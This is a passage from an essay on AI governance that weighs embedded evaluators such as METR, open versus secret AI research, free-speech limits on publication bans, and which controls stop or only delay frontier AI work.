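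This was not a covert project. OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and the victim was a government computer system. If a state can miss an intrusion into its own records for months, it will probably learn even less about a new training method that leaves no trace outside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined the risk that developers could lose control of their systems, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. It also placed one of its staff inside a company for three weeks to look for weaknesses in the company's safeguards. An embedded evaluator can question researchers, see models before release and notice problems that the company would not think to report.

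METR's work also shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. For its report on the four companies, METR had to plan its questions in advance and justify each one by a clear connection to the risk it was studying, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the information. During the three-week exercise, the evaluator could not tell even his manager how it was going.

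A friend of one METR researcher compared this arrangement to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the plans. It can confirm or correct what evaluators already suspect, but is poor at finding dangers they have not thought of. Evaluators have no power to search or punish, and they depend on the company for future access.

A law could remove some of these limits by giving evaluators a right of entry, requiring companies to answer open questions, and letting evaluators report a danger to the regulator without the company's consent. Even then, evaluators could enter only organisations the regulator knew about.

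### Whether AI research should be public or secret

In its *AI 2040* scenario, the AI Futures Project proposes a much more open system. Nearly everything an AI researcher can see, such as training code and experimental results, would be public, though model weights and customers' data would stay protected. Governments, academics and rival companies could then look for dangers together, and outsiders would no longer have to guess which questions to ask. Enforcement would also be easier, because a competitor's engineers could readily recognise a forbidden method and would have a strong incentive to report it.

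This would expose some of companies' most valuable secrets and reduce America's lead over China. It would also inform people whom nobody is inspecting. In the AI Futures Project's own example, a Chinese company finds an early way for models to keep learning after their release. The discovery is public, so experts around the world quickly debate whether to ban it, but the Project concedes that if there are any covert projects, "it would be a huge gift to them".

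How much a covert team gains from reading open research depends on how fast that research is advancing. Suppose open research makes training three times as efficient each year, while a covert team working alone manages only 1.2 times. After five years, the open methods are 243 times as efficient as at the start, and the covert team's own methods about 2.5 times. Reading all the open research would then help the team as much as having nearly 100 times as many chips. If the law slowed open research to 1.5 times a year, its methods would be only 7.6 times as efficient after five years, and reading it would help as much as having about three times as many chips. Openness is therefore much safer when the law also slows the discovery of new methods, as the scenario proposes.

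Some critics want the opposite policy, with severe penalties for spreading new methods. They argue that limits on large data centres will fail if somebody publishes a method that makes modest hardware dangerous. Much of the field's progress has come from laboratories publishing their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer. America already restricts what experts can publish about nuclear weapons and military radar, so these critics think it could do the same for AI. One of them would allow only researchers with a security clearance to learn about advanced methods, and would have American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories. Given enough political support, that critic would also ban paying AI researchers or training new ones.

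Keeping research secret could make covert projects easier. If the American and Chinese governments alone knew about a very efficient method, each could run it without the knowledge of the people best placed to object. *AI 2040*'s lead author also worries that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter limits if people wanted them and someone found a way to reduce that harm.

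In America the free-speech objection is a legal obstacle as well as a moral one. A paper explaining a training method is close to what Bernstein wanted to publish, so a ban on publishing it would be hard to defend in court. A ban on running a training job above a certain size should be much easier to defend, because it regulates an activity. Model weights are somewhere in between, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether they are speech. He argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

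A 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship provides a model for such protections. The Court held that a censor had to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. A regulator of AI papers could follow the same procedure, but it would have trouble meeting the burden of proof. The government persuaded Judge Warren by pointing to a weapon that already existed. It would be much harder to show that a particular training method might lead to disaster several models later.

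Opening research to inspectors but not to everyone would be a compromise. Laboratories would show new methods to a regulator, who could clear most of them for publication and ask a court to hold back a few. The regulator would see the dangers, and covert projects would learn less. But the public would have to trust officials it could not check, and the secrecy around the American framework gives it little reason to.

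Openness about research also does not settle who should decide what to ban. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan likes its openness but complains that the American and Chinese leaders in its example simply bargain and threaten each other until they agree. A single state could make these decisions through its ordinary legislature and courts. The critic also objects that the plan lets governments read nearly everything people do with AI, because only a tiny share of the world's chips could run models with a firm promise not to keep users' conversations. The plan's lead author replied that it would still work with much more private use.

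### Which controls stop work and which only delay it

Controls on publication have mainly caused delays, of about six months in Morland's case and several years for encryption in ordinary products. The delay tends to be shorter when more people are looking for the same idea. If 20 outside groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of finding a suppressed method, the chance that at least one finds it within two years is 87 per cent. With only two such groups, it is 19 per cent. A publication ban would therefore delay discovery for longer if other laws had already reduced the number of people doing the research.

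Funding rules can stop a project that has no other source of money, but frontier AI has many. Control of materials has worked best against groups that could not make their own, and the equivalent for AI is control of large clusters of chips. This can stop private groups from carrying out large training runs for as long as those runs need large clusters, but it does not stop small experiments. Licensing can stop work inside known organisations if the limit is clear and inspectors can see what happens before release. Neither the American framework nor the AI Act yet reliably lets them do so.

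AI companies have the best evidence on how long a publication ban would keep methods secret, because they already withhold some of their own. A regulator could ask them confidentially when they discovered each of, say, 50 methods, and compare those dates with when somebody outside published the same ideas. A ban would achieve little if the typical gap was six months, but might justify restricting free speech if it was four years, as with public-key cryptography. Employees who change jobs shorten the gap by taking ideas with them, while a ban that reduced outside research would lengthen it.

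Researchers could use the virus funding pause to estimate how much restricted work moves elsewhere, by comparing the number of relevant experiments in America and abroad before, during and after the pause. If American laboratories did 40 fewer than expected and foreign ones did 10 more, up to a quarter of the lost work could have moved abroad. This estimate would be better than a guess, although AI researchers might move more readily than virologists, who need special laboratories.

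Regulators could also measure how late they hear about developments inside companies. Each developer would record when an internal model first passed a set of capability tests and when any serious accident happened, and auditors would compare those dates with when officials found out. A delay of a few days would suggest that a state could enforce limits on the companies it knows about. If the delay was usually several months, as it was with the Medicare portal, officials would learn about forbidden work only after the company had used the results.
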